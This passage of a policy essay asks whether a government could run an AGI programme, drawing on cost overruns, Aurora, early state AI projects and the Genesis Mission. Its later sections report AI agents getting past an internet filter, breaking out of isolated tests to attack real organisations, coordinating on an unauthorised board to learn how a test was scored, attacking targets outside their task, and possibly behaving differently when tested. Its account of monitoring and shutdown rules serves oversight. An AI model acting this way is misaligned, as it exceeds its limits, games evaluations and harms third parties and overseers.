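Those extreme cases follow a power law, a pattern in which very large values are much more common than a bell curve would predict. Among projects that cost more than twice their estimate, about 11% of the total, the share that ended above x times the estimate is roughly

(x/2)^(−1.3)

By this formula, 41% of the projects cost more than four times the estimate, and 12% cost more than ten times. The average cost of projects in this group is almost nine times the estimate.

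Because a power law has the same shape at every scale, the expected final cost of a programme already in trouble is always about 4.3 times the cost it has reached. If costs have reached triple the budget, the expected final cost is about 13 times the budget. The multiplier is very uncertain, ranging from about 3 to 8 within the margin of error for the exponent, but across that range an existing overrun is a reason to expect further increases.

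To explain the pattern, Flyvbjerg and colleagues simulated projects with 300 components. About half had no links to others, most of the rest had a few, and one had 75. In each of 5,000 runs, one component ran over budget and passed the same overrun to everything that depended on it. The largest overruns followed a similar power law. This shows that links between components could cause the pattern, but not that they do, because the researchers assumed for simplicity that overruns pass on at full strength. If the explanation is right, a programme can reduce its risk by keeping parts separate enough that one can fail without affecting the others.

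Public projects cost an average of 2.1 times their estimates and private ones 1.4 times, with medians of 1.0 and 0.9. The higher public average is weaker evidence against governments than it looks, because a few extreme projects can move an average a long way, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no significant difference between the extremes of the two groups. The samples also favour the companies, because only 29 of the 367 firms contacted agreed to share their records, and firms that track their costs carefully may also control them better. Agencies had to share theirs because the researchers used freedom of information requests. An earlier study of 1,471 IT projects by Flyvbjerg and Budzier also found little difference between the sectors, and one project in six had overrun its budget by an average of 200%.

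Failed IT projects helped to bankrupt the American retailer Kmart and the British firm Auto Windscreens, whereas a government agency that wastes its budget usually survives. Bankruptcy removes some bad managers from the private sector, but that would help little if the failed company were running the country's only AGI project.

These data may understate the risk for both sectors, because they leave out cancelled projects such as the Virtual Case File. They also cover much smaller projects. The average estimate was $6.6 million and the largest was $593.5 million, whereas a project on the Manhattan Project's scale would spend $122 billion in its peak year. Risk was similar for small and large projects within the sample, but this may not hold at 200 times the size of the largest.

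An AGI programme would also contain several kinds of project, and some kinds overrun far more than others. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner put the average cost overrun at 16% for coal and gas power stations and 120% for nuclear ones. Planners could therefore budget for a gas-fired data centre with some confidence, but they have no good set of past projects for estimating the cost of the research done inside it.

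### Choosing the past that suits the argument

The three successes are a biased sample, because they are famous for having succeeded. Several governments looked into an atomic bomb during the Second World War, and Gosling notes that only the American effort produced one before the war ended. German scientists were little nearer to a weapon in 1945 than in 1939, despite an early lead in fission research, and Japan managed only to build several cyclotrons. France fell to the German army in 1940, and Britain joined the American project. Someone who considered all these efforts would be much less confident that a government bomb programme would succeed than someone who looked only at Los Alamos.

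From 1946, the United States spent about 15 years and $1 billion on a crash programme to build an aircraft powered by a nuclear reactor. The programme had a clear goal, able engineers, military urgency and two competing engine designs, but it never flew a nuclear-powered aircraft. Kennedy cancelled it in March 1961, two months before he asked Congress to send astronauts to the Moon.

Groves had powers that a peacetime director would not. He took possession of land before its owners had agreed a price, borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury for his magnets, and filled technical jobs with soldiers. Warp Speed took place during an emergency in which nearly everyone wanted the same result. An AGI project might get comparable powers after an attack or a disaster, but its planners shouldn't assume it will.

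People could also verify that all three programmes had met their goals. The bomb exploded, the astronauts came home, and vaccinated people fell ill less often than others. Officials will have no single test that shows they have built AGI, much less that it is safe. A model could do very well on every test its builders set and still behave badly in use.

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, also object to the nuclear comparison, because the bomb had a single use while AGI would be valuable in countless fields. They argue that leading in AGI therefore means spreading it through the economy as well as inventing it first. They prefer the model of Apollo, which was civilian and public, and they want government money to support technical approaches that companies neglect. Such funding would restore some of the variety a central programme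 might lose. But Apollo developed its technology for one purpose, reaching the Moon, and any wider uses were incidental, so it is a better model of openness than of how to run research with many possible uses.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that people in government now often compare AI development to the Manhattan Project, and that the energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". She finds the comparison useful only as a warning against leaving enormous decisions to single individuals. Company heads now decide when to release models that could harm millions of people, much as a president alone can order a nuclear strike. But she also cites experts who point out that nuclear weapons have no equivalent of releasing a powerful, improvable tool to the public. Groves only had to deliver bombs to an air force, whereas whoever runs an AGI programme would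 also have to decide who may use the result, and for what.

According to an article in Mint, the American government started the atomic programme, supervised all of it and understood the science, none of which is true of AI. This is right about 1945 but overstates the government's role and knowledge at the beginning. In 1939 and 1940, university scientists did most of the work, and private foundations paid for most of it. The first officer the Army put in charge knew nothing about nuclear physics. The government came to understand the science by bringing those university scientists into the project, and they had no product to sell and no shareholders to satisfy.

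## Government computing and AI programmes

Governments have bought some of the world's largest computers and have occasionally tried to build AI themselves. These efforts are more like an AGI programme than building a bomb or landing on the Moon was, because officials had to choose chips and computing methods before anyone knew which would work.

### Aurora and Frontier

The US Department of Energy has bought two supercomputers that reached exascale, a speed of a billion billion calculations a second. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, reached it in May 2022 with AMD chips. Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, reached it two years later, after Intel had cancelled the chip that Aurora's original design depended on.

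Argonne announced Aurora in April 2015. Intel would deliver a 180-petaflop (0.18-exaflop) machine in 2018 for $200 million, using a processor called Knights Hill that it had not yet built. The choice was defensible because Intel led the world in chip manufacturing and Argonne had years of experience with IBM machines of a similar design. The department had also ordered two supercomputers with IBM processors and Nvidia GPUs, so Aurora gave it an alternative if that combination disappointed. In July 2015, Intel said the manufacturing process Knights Hill needed would be late.

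By September 2017, officials knew that the Aurora supercomputer could not arrive on time. Feldman (2017) reported in *Retooled Aurora Supercomputer Will Be Americas First Exascale System* that they had postponed it to 2021 and raised its planned speed to more than one exaflop. They also wanted it to train AI models, which had not been a main purpose of the first design. A review committee praised the bold strategy and saw "a credible path to success", although the machine would need a processor about five times as powerful as the one Intel was struggling to make.

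Intel's new plan, made public in March 2019, relied on a GPU called Ponte Vecchio. Intel had not yet sold a GPU for data centres. The department signed a $500 million contract anyway, and two months later chose AMD for Frontier.

In July 2020 Intel announced another manufacturing delay, and by then the department had no good options left. The analyst Addison Snell told insideHPC that Intel should use Nvidia's GPUs instead. Another analyst, Karl Freund, doubted this would work, because the designers had tied the processors and GPUs so closely that Nvidia's chips would have slowed the machine down. That autumn a senior official confirmed that Aurora was behind schedule and that Frontier would come first, according to Data Center Dynamics.

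Workers installed the last of Aurora's 10,624 blades, the thin servers that hold its chips, in June 2023. That November, about half of the machine reached 585 petaflops, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, which runs it. The whole machine opened to researchers in January 2025, about six years after the original date. Frontier was only about a year late.

### Why the department stayed with Intel

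The best available explanation comes from analysts, not from the department. Freund thought officials had expected AMD to win the other two exascale machines, Frontier and El Capitan, and did not want to depend on it for all three. He also thought they wanted to preserve competition among American chipmakers. Another argument for Intel was that it made its chips in its own factories, while AMD's were made in Taiwan. Intel weakened that argument in 2020 by saying it might also use outside factories.

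This reasoning was better than the outcome suggests. If the department had bought all three machines from AMD, one fault in AMD's design or one crisis in Taiwan could have delayed them all. But officials could have diversified by choosing Nvidia, the leading maker of GPUs for supercomputers, instead of a company that had just failed to deliver. The Next Platform (2023), a trade publication, noted that none of the department's exascale machines used Nvidia's chips.

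Having two suppliers limited the damage because Frontier did not depend on the parts Intel was failing to make. American scientists had an exascale machine in 2022 even though Aurora was unfinished. Argonne also installed Polaris, a much smaller machine with Nvidia GPUs, on which its researchers could prepare their software. An AGI programme that put all its money into one cluster would have no other large machine to use if that cluster were late.

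The government may have lost little money. Intel's federal division wrote off $300 million in 2021, and The Next Platform inferred that Argonne might be paying only the original $200 million. Even with its GPUs running at 61% of their rated speed, the finished machine has a peak of about two exaflops, 11 times that of the one Argonne first ordered. If Argonne paid $200 million, it got 11 times as much computing per dollar as in the original order. If it paid the full $500 million, it got about 4.5 times as much, roughly what ordinary progress in chips would have brought over those years. Either way, its researchers had to wait several more years to use the machine.

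Aurora is still useful. In November 2026 it ranked fourth among the world's supercomputers, one place behind Frontier (Tom's Hardware, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*, 2026).

### Two early attempts at machine intelligence

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project in 1982. It wanted computers that could reason, understand speech and translate languages within ten years. It set up an institute in Tokyo, staffed it with about 100 researchers on loan from electronics companies and others, and spent roughly $400 million.

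The ministry's central technical bet was that intelligence would come from logic programming, in which people write down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. Because ordinary computers did this slowly, the institute designed special machines with many processors working in parallel. By 1992 it had built some with up to 512 processors and had come close to the lower end of its speed target. But it had no program that could understand language as the ministry had hoped, and ordinary workstations had improved so quickly that few people needed the special hardware. The ministry offered the software free to anyone.

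The project had a steady budget and competent staff, and it mostly kept to its schedule. It failed because it chose the wrong method, and careful engineering could not make up for that.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) started the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, partly in response to Japan. It spent about $1 billion over ten years on chips, parallel computers, speech, vision and expert systems, which apply rules written by specialists. DARPA planned to combine these technologies in three military products: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles.

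The parts did not come together as planned. In 1985 the vehicle drove about a kilometre along a road at roughly walking pace, and DARPA ended the vehicle programme a few years later. In their history *Strategic Computing* (2002), Alex Roland and Philip Shiman conclude that DARPA did not achieve machine intelligence but advanced several of the parts. It helped make parallel computing practical and paid for important work on speech recognition. A scheduling program that grew out of the research helped the US military move troops and supplies for the 1991 Gulf War.

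DARPA also paid for some of the research that later mattered most. In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University trained a small neural network to steer a van by watching a human driver. Today's language models are also neural networks, but such work was then a minor part of the programme. DARPA could support it because, unlike the Japanese ministry, it had not committed to one theory of intelligence.

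Private investors made the same mistakes in those years. Symbolics, which sold computers designed for AI programs, went bankrupt in 1993, and many companies closed the groups they had set up to build expert systems. But other companies were free to keep trying different methods, while in Japan one ministry had chosen the method for a large part of the country's researchers.

### Language models built with public money

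Several governments have since paid for large language models, or supplied the computers to train them. A common estimate of the number of calculations in a training run is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the weights) that the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training data. By this formula, BLOOM's 176 billion parameters and 366 billion tokens give about 3.9 × 10²³ calculations.

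| Model | Who built it | Date | Calculations and chips | People | Compared with the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | Volunteers led by the company Hugging Face, on a French public computer | July 2022 | 3.9 × 10²³, on 384 GPUs | Over 1,000, mostly part-time | Behind GPT-3, which was two years older, in a broad test in English |
| Falcon 180B | A state research institute in Abu Dhabi | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10²⁴, on up to 4,096 rented GPUs | 14 authors on the main paper | Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
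| AuroraGPT | Argonne | Announced in 2023 | Early models of about 7 billion parameters, on Aurora | Laboratory staff and partners | Far smaller than frontier models |
| Apertus 70B | Two Swiss universities and the national computing centre | September 2025 | 6.3 × 10²⁴, on up to 4,096 GPUs | About 100 named contributors | More than a year behind |
| K-EXAONE | LG, in South Korea's national project | Around the start of 2026 | About 1.5 × 10²⁴ | A company laboratory | Close to open models of its size, behind the best closed ones |

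BLOOM's builders had little compute and used it inefficiently, though they could hardly have known. In March 2022, the month they began the run, DeepMind published evidence that developers were making models too large and training them on too little text. DeepMind recommended about 20 tokens per parameter, but BLOOM had about two. Following that ratio with the same compute, the team would have trained a model of 57 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens. Companies had made the same mistake with GPT-3 and OPT-175B, but they could correct it in their next run, whereas the BLOOM team had a one-off grant of computing time.

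Falcon is the best evidence that a government with money can approach the frontier quickly. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute trained it on GPUs rented from Amazon, so it did not have to buy a supercomputer. Its small team included several people who had worked at the French AI company LightOn. Falcon 180B beat Meta's Llama 2 on several standard tests, but GPT-4, released six months earlier, had used more than five times as much compute by Epoch AI's estimate. Abu Dhabi then turned to much smaller models instead of trying to catch up.

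Apertus and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B have the same number of parameters and were trained on about the same amount of text, so they allow an unusually direct comparison of their developers' skill. The final training run took about six million GPU-hours for Apertus and seven million for Llama. On a set of basic language tests, Apertus's developers reported 67.5% for the Swiss model and 67.3% for Meta's. But Apertus was well behind comparable models on knowledge and mathematics, and it came out 14 months after Llama 3.1.

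A public team could therefore carry out a large run competently. The remaining gap may partly reflect experience, but the Swiss team also left out text from websites whose owners had since objected to AI training, and Meta could spend far more on the later stages that teach a model to solve problems. The Swiss team's main disadvantage against the leading companies was a lack of money. The estimates for GPT-4.5 imply that it used between 86 and 396 million GPU-hours, at least 14 times as many as Apertus.

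AuroraGPT had a different problem because it had to share the Aurora supercomputer with other research. Intel said in 2023 that it and Argonne were aiming for scientific models of up to a trillion parameters. Training a trillion-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter would require about 1.2 × 10²⁶ calculations. That would take all of Aurora more than four months at the fastest speed it reached in 2024 on a benchmark of the low-precision arithmetic used in AI, and real training runs more slowly than the benchmark. But Argonne had bought Aurora for many kinds of science, and researchers in fields from cancer to cosmology were waiting to use it, so an AGI programme would need its own machine.

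South Korea's knock-out project has tested officials' judgement more than the others. The government promised each of five teams about 500 advanced GPUs at first and more than 1,000 to those that survived. In January 2026 it eliminated two teams, including that of Naver, the country's largest search company. Naver had used a component with weights from the Chinese company Alibaba, and officials decided that its model was not independent enough. The decision followed from the project's purpose, but it meant performance alone did not determine the result.

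None of these governments spent as much as a leading company, so their results don't show whether a government could build a frontier model with a frontier budget. The results suggest that a competent public team can reproduce methods that are a year or two old. To be first, the team would also have to choose methods that nobody had yet shown to work.

### The Genesis Mission after one year

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, is a platform for scientific research, not an attempt to build AGI. Its projects apply AI to particular problems, although officials now describe its aim as "Super Intelligence for science". One project will build a simulation of an experimental fusion device, and another will enlarge a database of RNA structures fivefold, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super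 Intelligence* (2026).

The Department of Energy selected 278 projects in July. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four. The largest, worth $60 million over three years, will use AI to help build and run nuclear plants faster and more cheaply, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Further awards in October, including 12 larger grants worth $159 million, brought the first year's total to 297. Each of the 12 is worth about $13 million, roughly a thirtieth of what GPT-4.5's final run cost.

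Funding hundreds of independent teams is a sensible way to look for a few outstanding ideas, and the department has long experience of judging scientific proposals. But this work is much less demanding for officials than an AGI programme would be, because a bad choice among 297 wastes only one grant and nobody has to make all the projects work together.

About 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, and companies another $2.5 billion, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The mission's director, Darío Gil, cannot spend either sum as he likes. Agencies may be counting research they would have paid for anyway. The companies are contributing computing time, access to models and other help. If they value these donations at their normal prices, they can report much more than the donations cost them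 to provide.

Gil said that the mission had achieved a lot in a year but lacked the funding to have the impact it should. He described it as a ten-year effort. Laboratories still have to upgrade scientific instruments, and clean up and label old data so that AI models can learn from it.

### Computers that suppliers help to pay for

The most unusual feature is that a company contributes some of the money or equipment for the mission's computers and gets some of the computing capacity in return. In an ordinary purchase, the government pays the whole price and controls the machine.

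Lux, the first computer dedicated to the mission, works this way. AMD supplied most of the components and some of the funding, HPE built the machine, and Oak Ridge operates it. TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026) reported that half of its capacity goes to Genesis projects and the rest is for sale. Lux has just over 4,000 GPUs and opened to scientists in November 2026, a little over a year after the agreement. That was later than the early 2026 start the partners had hoped for, but still fast for a public supercomputer.

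The method lets a laboratory start before Congress has approved the full price, and it gives the supplier a reason to finish, since the supplier earns nothing from idle chips. But a laboratory that needs AMD's contribution will use AMD's chips, even if another company's would suit the work better. Officials also have to value what the government gives in return, such as land, electricity and years of computing time, and there is no market price for a place inside a national laboratory.

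### What Congress did with the request

For fiscal 2027 the White House asked for $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum in the Department of Energy. Most of this was existing funding. According to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, the administration would have moved the $1.2 billion from the department's Office of Science, whose budget would have fallen by 13%.

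The House bill gave the new office no money. But it raised the Office of Science's budget to $8.525 billion and increased support for computing and AI, including Genesis, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Energy Water Bill Summary*. AGU (2026), an association of Earth and space scientists, reported that the committee also asked for more detail on the mission's costs and infrastructure needs. The House therefore supported the research but rejected the new structure. It treated other parts of the reorganisation similarly, agreeing to fund only two of six proposed accounts, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *House Appropriations Committee Passes FY2027 Dept of Energy Funding Bill*.

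The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its draft on 12 November. FedScoop puts the draft's ceiling for Genesis work at about $467.8 million across three offices, or 39% of the request, although the two sums may not cover the same activities. At the end of November, Congress had not passed either version, and the department was operating under a continuing resolution due to expire on 11 December. The chairman of the responsible House subcommittee had predicted in October that the bill would pass by that date, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA*.

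The Pentagon has asked for far more for the same year, including $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That is close to what OpenAI has committed for compute in 2026. But the administration put the money in a special budget bill that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, and the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel said in the autumn that Congress had run out of time to pass one.

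### Equinox and Solstice

In October 2025, a month before the Genesis Mission began, the Department of Energy announced two much larger machines for Argonne, which it would build with Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle. Equinox would have 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs and Solstice 100,000. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility said in *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* that construction for Equinox would begin at once and that researchers would be able to train new frontier models for open science on both machines. The machines could therefore bring the department closer to building general models than any of its present projects do.

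Marshall (2025), in *DOE teams with Oracle, Nvidia to build its largest AI supercomputer*, reported that Equinox was due in the first half of 2026. By the end of November, Argonne does not appear to have announced that Equinox was running. Reports that month called Lux the first computer dedicated to Genesis, which also suggests that Equinox had not opened. The agreement gave the department's researchers immediate access to some of Oracle's existing computers, so they could start work without waiting for Equinox.

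The department gave no price or delivery date for Solstice. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't* described it as a second phase that would draw 200 megawatts. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, found it unclear who was paying for the machine, where it would be built or what research it was for.

Some of those questions were still open nine months later, in July 2026, when Argonne asked companies and universities how they might help build and use a centre with 100,000 GPUs on its grounds. Nvidia had agreed to supply chips, but Argonne still needed a partner to finance and build the centre. Smith (2026), in *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*, reports that the first phase alone would take at least $6 billion of private money over 18 months. The centre is probably Solstice under another name, since the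 size, site and chip supplier are the same, though Smith does not say so.

If so, the government announced its largest AI computer before it had arranged to pay for it. The $6 billion is about 13 times the Senate's ceiling for all Genesis work in the department, so Congress is unlikely to fill the gap if investors decline. By the earlier delay formula for fixed designs, a long wait would also make Blackwell chips a poor purchase, unless Argonne lets its partner supply a newer generation.

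Oracle has already built a cluster of this size for a private customer, OpenAI, which trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Blackwell GPUs at Oracle's site in Abilene, Texas, according to a company announcement published by Investing News Network, *NVIDIA and Oracle Expand NVIDIA Vera Rubin to Multi-Gigawatt Scale*. Abilene had a head start, since work there began in 2024, but the same chips, supplier and engineering were available to both projects. OpenAI could promise Oracle years of payments for the capacity, while Argonne was still asking who might want to reserve some.

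## Safety and security decisions

A government that had built a cluster as large as OpenAI's in Abilene would also have to decide when to stop the work running on it, when a model was safe to use and how to keep spies from copying the weights. Having good engineers doesn't guarantee that it would make these decisions well. NASA had excellent engineers but lost two space shuttles after managers dismissed the engineers' warnings.

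### A decision to stop

On 20 September 2026, an agent (a model that takes actions by itself) in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent a query to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. Suppose the night staff of a state programme saw signs of the same thing.

The log may show only a forbidden connection, and not whether an outsider planted instructions in something the agent read or the agent found the gap without prompting. Only the second could be a control incident under the definition in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA. In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's limits and that neither the operator nor an attacker told it to take. This includes exploiting somebody's configuration mistake, according to National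 Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026). The night shift would need a specialist to trace what the agent had read and done before anyone could tell which case this was.

But staff can stop the run without knowing the cause. The three agencies recommend written shutdown rules, including rules for when a monitor fails or is tampered with, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. A technician could follow such a rule without asking permission, much as any sailor on a carrier's deck can halt flight operations. Software may have to act first, because agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, as experts warned at a government workshop described in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

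Deciding how many false alarms to accept is harder for the night shift. Suppose a real incident happens on one day in 200, and the alarm sounds on 90% of those days and on 5% of ordinary days. It will sound about 20 times a year, and about 18 of those alarms will be false. If each alarm stops the run for half a day, the programme loses about ten days a year, or $14 million to $71 million on a cluster like GPT-4.5's. That is cheap if it prevents one serious escape, but staff who have sat through 18 false alarms will be tempted to ignore the next alarm.

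Restarting takes more judgement. Before a restart, the agencies want operators to confirm that the monitors and shutdown mechanisms work, and senior leaders to be satisfied with the remaining risk. Those leaders will need someone to tell them whether the agent is likely to try again, and will have to understand the answer.

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposed that both technical staff and leaders of a state project should be able to order an emergency pause. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would approve or refuse each new training run. Technical teams would report to the board at regular intervals, whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability, and whenever effective compute, which counts improvements in method as well as computing power, had grown by a set factor. At the time, OpenAI used a factor of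 two, Anthropic four and Google DeepMind six. A 500-fold increase like the one Berg and Ho imagined would trigger about nine reports under OpenAI's rule and three under Google DeepMind's.

Governments can deliver a warning quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse cites CRITIC, the American system for urgent intelligence, which in its first year cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. But the official who receives the warning may still have strong reasons to carry on. AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the head of President Trump's AI task force, told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". An official who believed that would find it hard to accept Aschenbrenner's three-month delay when the evidence was ambiguous and China appeared to be moving ahead.

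### Challenger and Columbia

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints, and wanted to wait for at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far. NASA managers disputed their reasoning, and one asked whether he was supposed to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers and approved the launch. A joint failed and all seven astronauts died.

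The engineers were right but presented their evidence badly. They showed O-ring damage at both 53°F and 75°F, which made temperature look unimportant, and left out the flights without damage. The presidential commission that investigated the accident counted every flight and found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include the four coldest would have been about 0.3%. NASA had the data for this calculation on the night before the launch.

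The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent nearly a decade studying the decision to launch Challenger. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she found that managers had mostly followed the rules, contrary to the popular view that they had knowingly broken them to keep to the schedule. Engineers and managers had seen O-ring damage for years, analysed it and classed it as an acceptable risk, and each safe return made somewhat worse damage seem acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. When Thiokol's engineers objected to the launch, NASA demanded numbers, as it usually did, and did not accept an experienced engineer's unease as evidence. The officials who gave the final order to launch had not heard about the objection.

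Seventeen years later, a piece of insulating foam struck Columbia's wing 82 seconds after launch. Engineers asked for military photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. Analysts estimated the damage with software designed for debris hundreds of times smaller. They discounted its prediction of serious damage because it usually overestimated. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February 2003, killing another seven astronauts.

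The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's organisation as much as the foam that struck the shuttle. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, so managers saw it as a maintenance problem, and they were under pressure to meet a deadline for the International Space Station. The board found that engineers in effect had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have demanded proof that it was safe. It recommended giving technical decisions to an authority that had no responsibility for schedule or cost.

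People inside the programme had recognised the danger both times, so better recruitment would not have saved either crew. John Houbolt went over his superiors' heads during Apollo, but he had months to win the argument, while Thiokol's engineers had one evening. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a channel that must resolve an engineer's complaint as well as record it, and a representative who can argue the case while keeping the engineer anonymous. An AGI programme would also risk normalising small violations. For example, if agents break out of their limits 20 times and do no harm, someone will propose relaxing the limits.

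### Testing finished models

Governments can already find dangerous abilities in models they did not build. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on hacking exercises and simulated attacks on whole networks. Mythos was the first model to complete one long attack on a simulated company, although it failed in most attempts. The company had no staff defending it, so the test didn't measure how Mythos would do against a well-protected one.

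The institute also tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's filters on hacking requests switched off. In 29.2% of simulation runs, Astra attacked targets outside its task, without being asked, through the software those targets relied on. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs. This test is more relevant to the stop decision than a test of how well a model hacks on request, because it measures what the model does without being asked.

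The US centre has done skilled work too. In 2025, when it was still called CAISI, it found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI fixed them within about a day. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the October advice on incidents draws on the centre's experience running secure tests of frontier models.

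Officials still have to decide how much testing is enough. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, they can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about

3/n

Three hundred tests without a failure suggest a failure rate below 1%, but an official who wants to rule out a rate above one in a million needs about three million such tests. These estimates hold only if the tests resemble real use and the model behaves the same way when it can detect that it is being tested. An agency can set the number of tests by rule, but only experts can judge whether the tests are relevant. NASA's analysts had a similar problem when they used a program designed for small debris to analyse a large piece of foam.

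Testers also need to see how an agent reached its result. The AI researcher Sayash Kapoor told AP that an agent can appear to have booked a flight correctly but have made a huge mistake on the way, and that an evaluator who doesn't check every step will miss it. He said there was still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

In June 2026 Trump ordered the creation of a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The government asks developers whose models reach a secret threshold for up to 30 days' access before the first release to trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers'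 money, check the work.

Testing a finished model for thirty days is very different from directing its development. Testers can find a flaw and argue for a delay, but they don't have to work out which data or training method caused it. Someone directing the training run has to decide whether to repair the model or start again, and the chips sit idle until they do. They also have to act on partial evidence, because some dangerous behaviour may appear during training, months before there is a model to send to a testing agency. The British and American results are good evidence that a state could run its own final tests, but much weaker evidence that it could decide when to stop a run.

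### What went wrong at the companies

Officials would not have to do very well to improve on the companies' record in 2026. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

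On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. One model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Meta and Google have also disclosed misconfigured evaluations. These companies employ some of the best AI researchers, but they failed to isolate their test environments and monitor what left them, tasks that call for careful technicians with checklists. The three US agencies now advise developers to expect agents to find and exploit such mistakes frequently.

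A state might do this part better than the companies, since it has long kept secret networks separate from the internet. But a government can miss an intrusion into its own systems. An OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal in June, and the government was told in September. The delay reflects badly on OpenAI, but it also suggests that officials had not noticed the agent themselves.

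OpenAI reacted faster to the incident in September than it had in July. It stopped the affected run, announced a much wider pause in training its most capable models with tools, and later shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. A company under heavy commercial pressure can therefore stop, at least after a public embarrassment. Nobody outside OpenAI could have forced it to stop as quickly.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

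Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. The companies agreed to monitor their models with internal controls, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor and give oversight to an independent committee of the board. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the one-page text has no penalties, sets no technical standards for the auditor and assigns no agency to supervise compliance. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts the accord with the June order, under which the government examines models itself.

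The administration met the companies on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by the end of January. Their board committees will also aim to meet by the end of January. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards those auditors will check.

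Clayton's Super Intelligence Force, announced on 4 October, is due to report by about the beginning of February. It will also review how companies report breaches and hacks to the government, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Its other leaders are Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, the Pentagon's Emil Michael and Scott Kupor of the federal personnel agency. Clayton is a corporate lawyer and former financial regulator with no background in the technology industry. Michael and Kupor have worked at or invested in technology companies, but none of the four is an AI researcher.

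The White House does not appear to have announced a technical staff for the Force, although it has drawn on officials from the US testing centre. In November the Justice Department announced its own task force, which will be the department's main point of contact with Clayton's, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that the department's task force is made up of members from the FBI and the department's legal divisions. They are well placed to prosecute people who misuse AI, but the stop decision requires people who can read a training log.

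A lawyer can chair such a body well if experts advise him and he can follow their disagreements, as Groves did without being a physicist. It is too early to tell whether Clayton can do this. In the two months since October, the Force has coordinated agencies and set dates for companies, but it has not had to decide whether a particular model was safe.

### Protecting the weights

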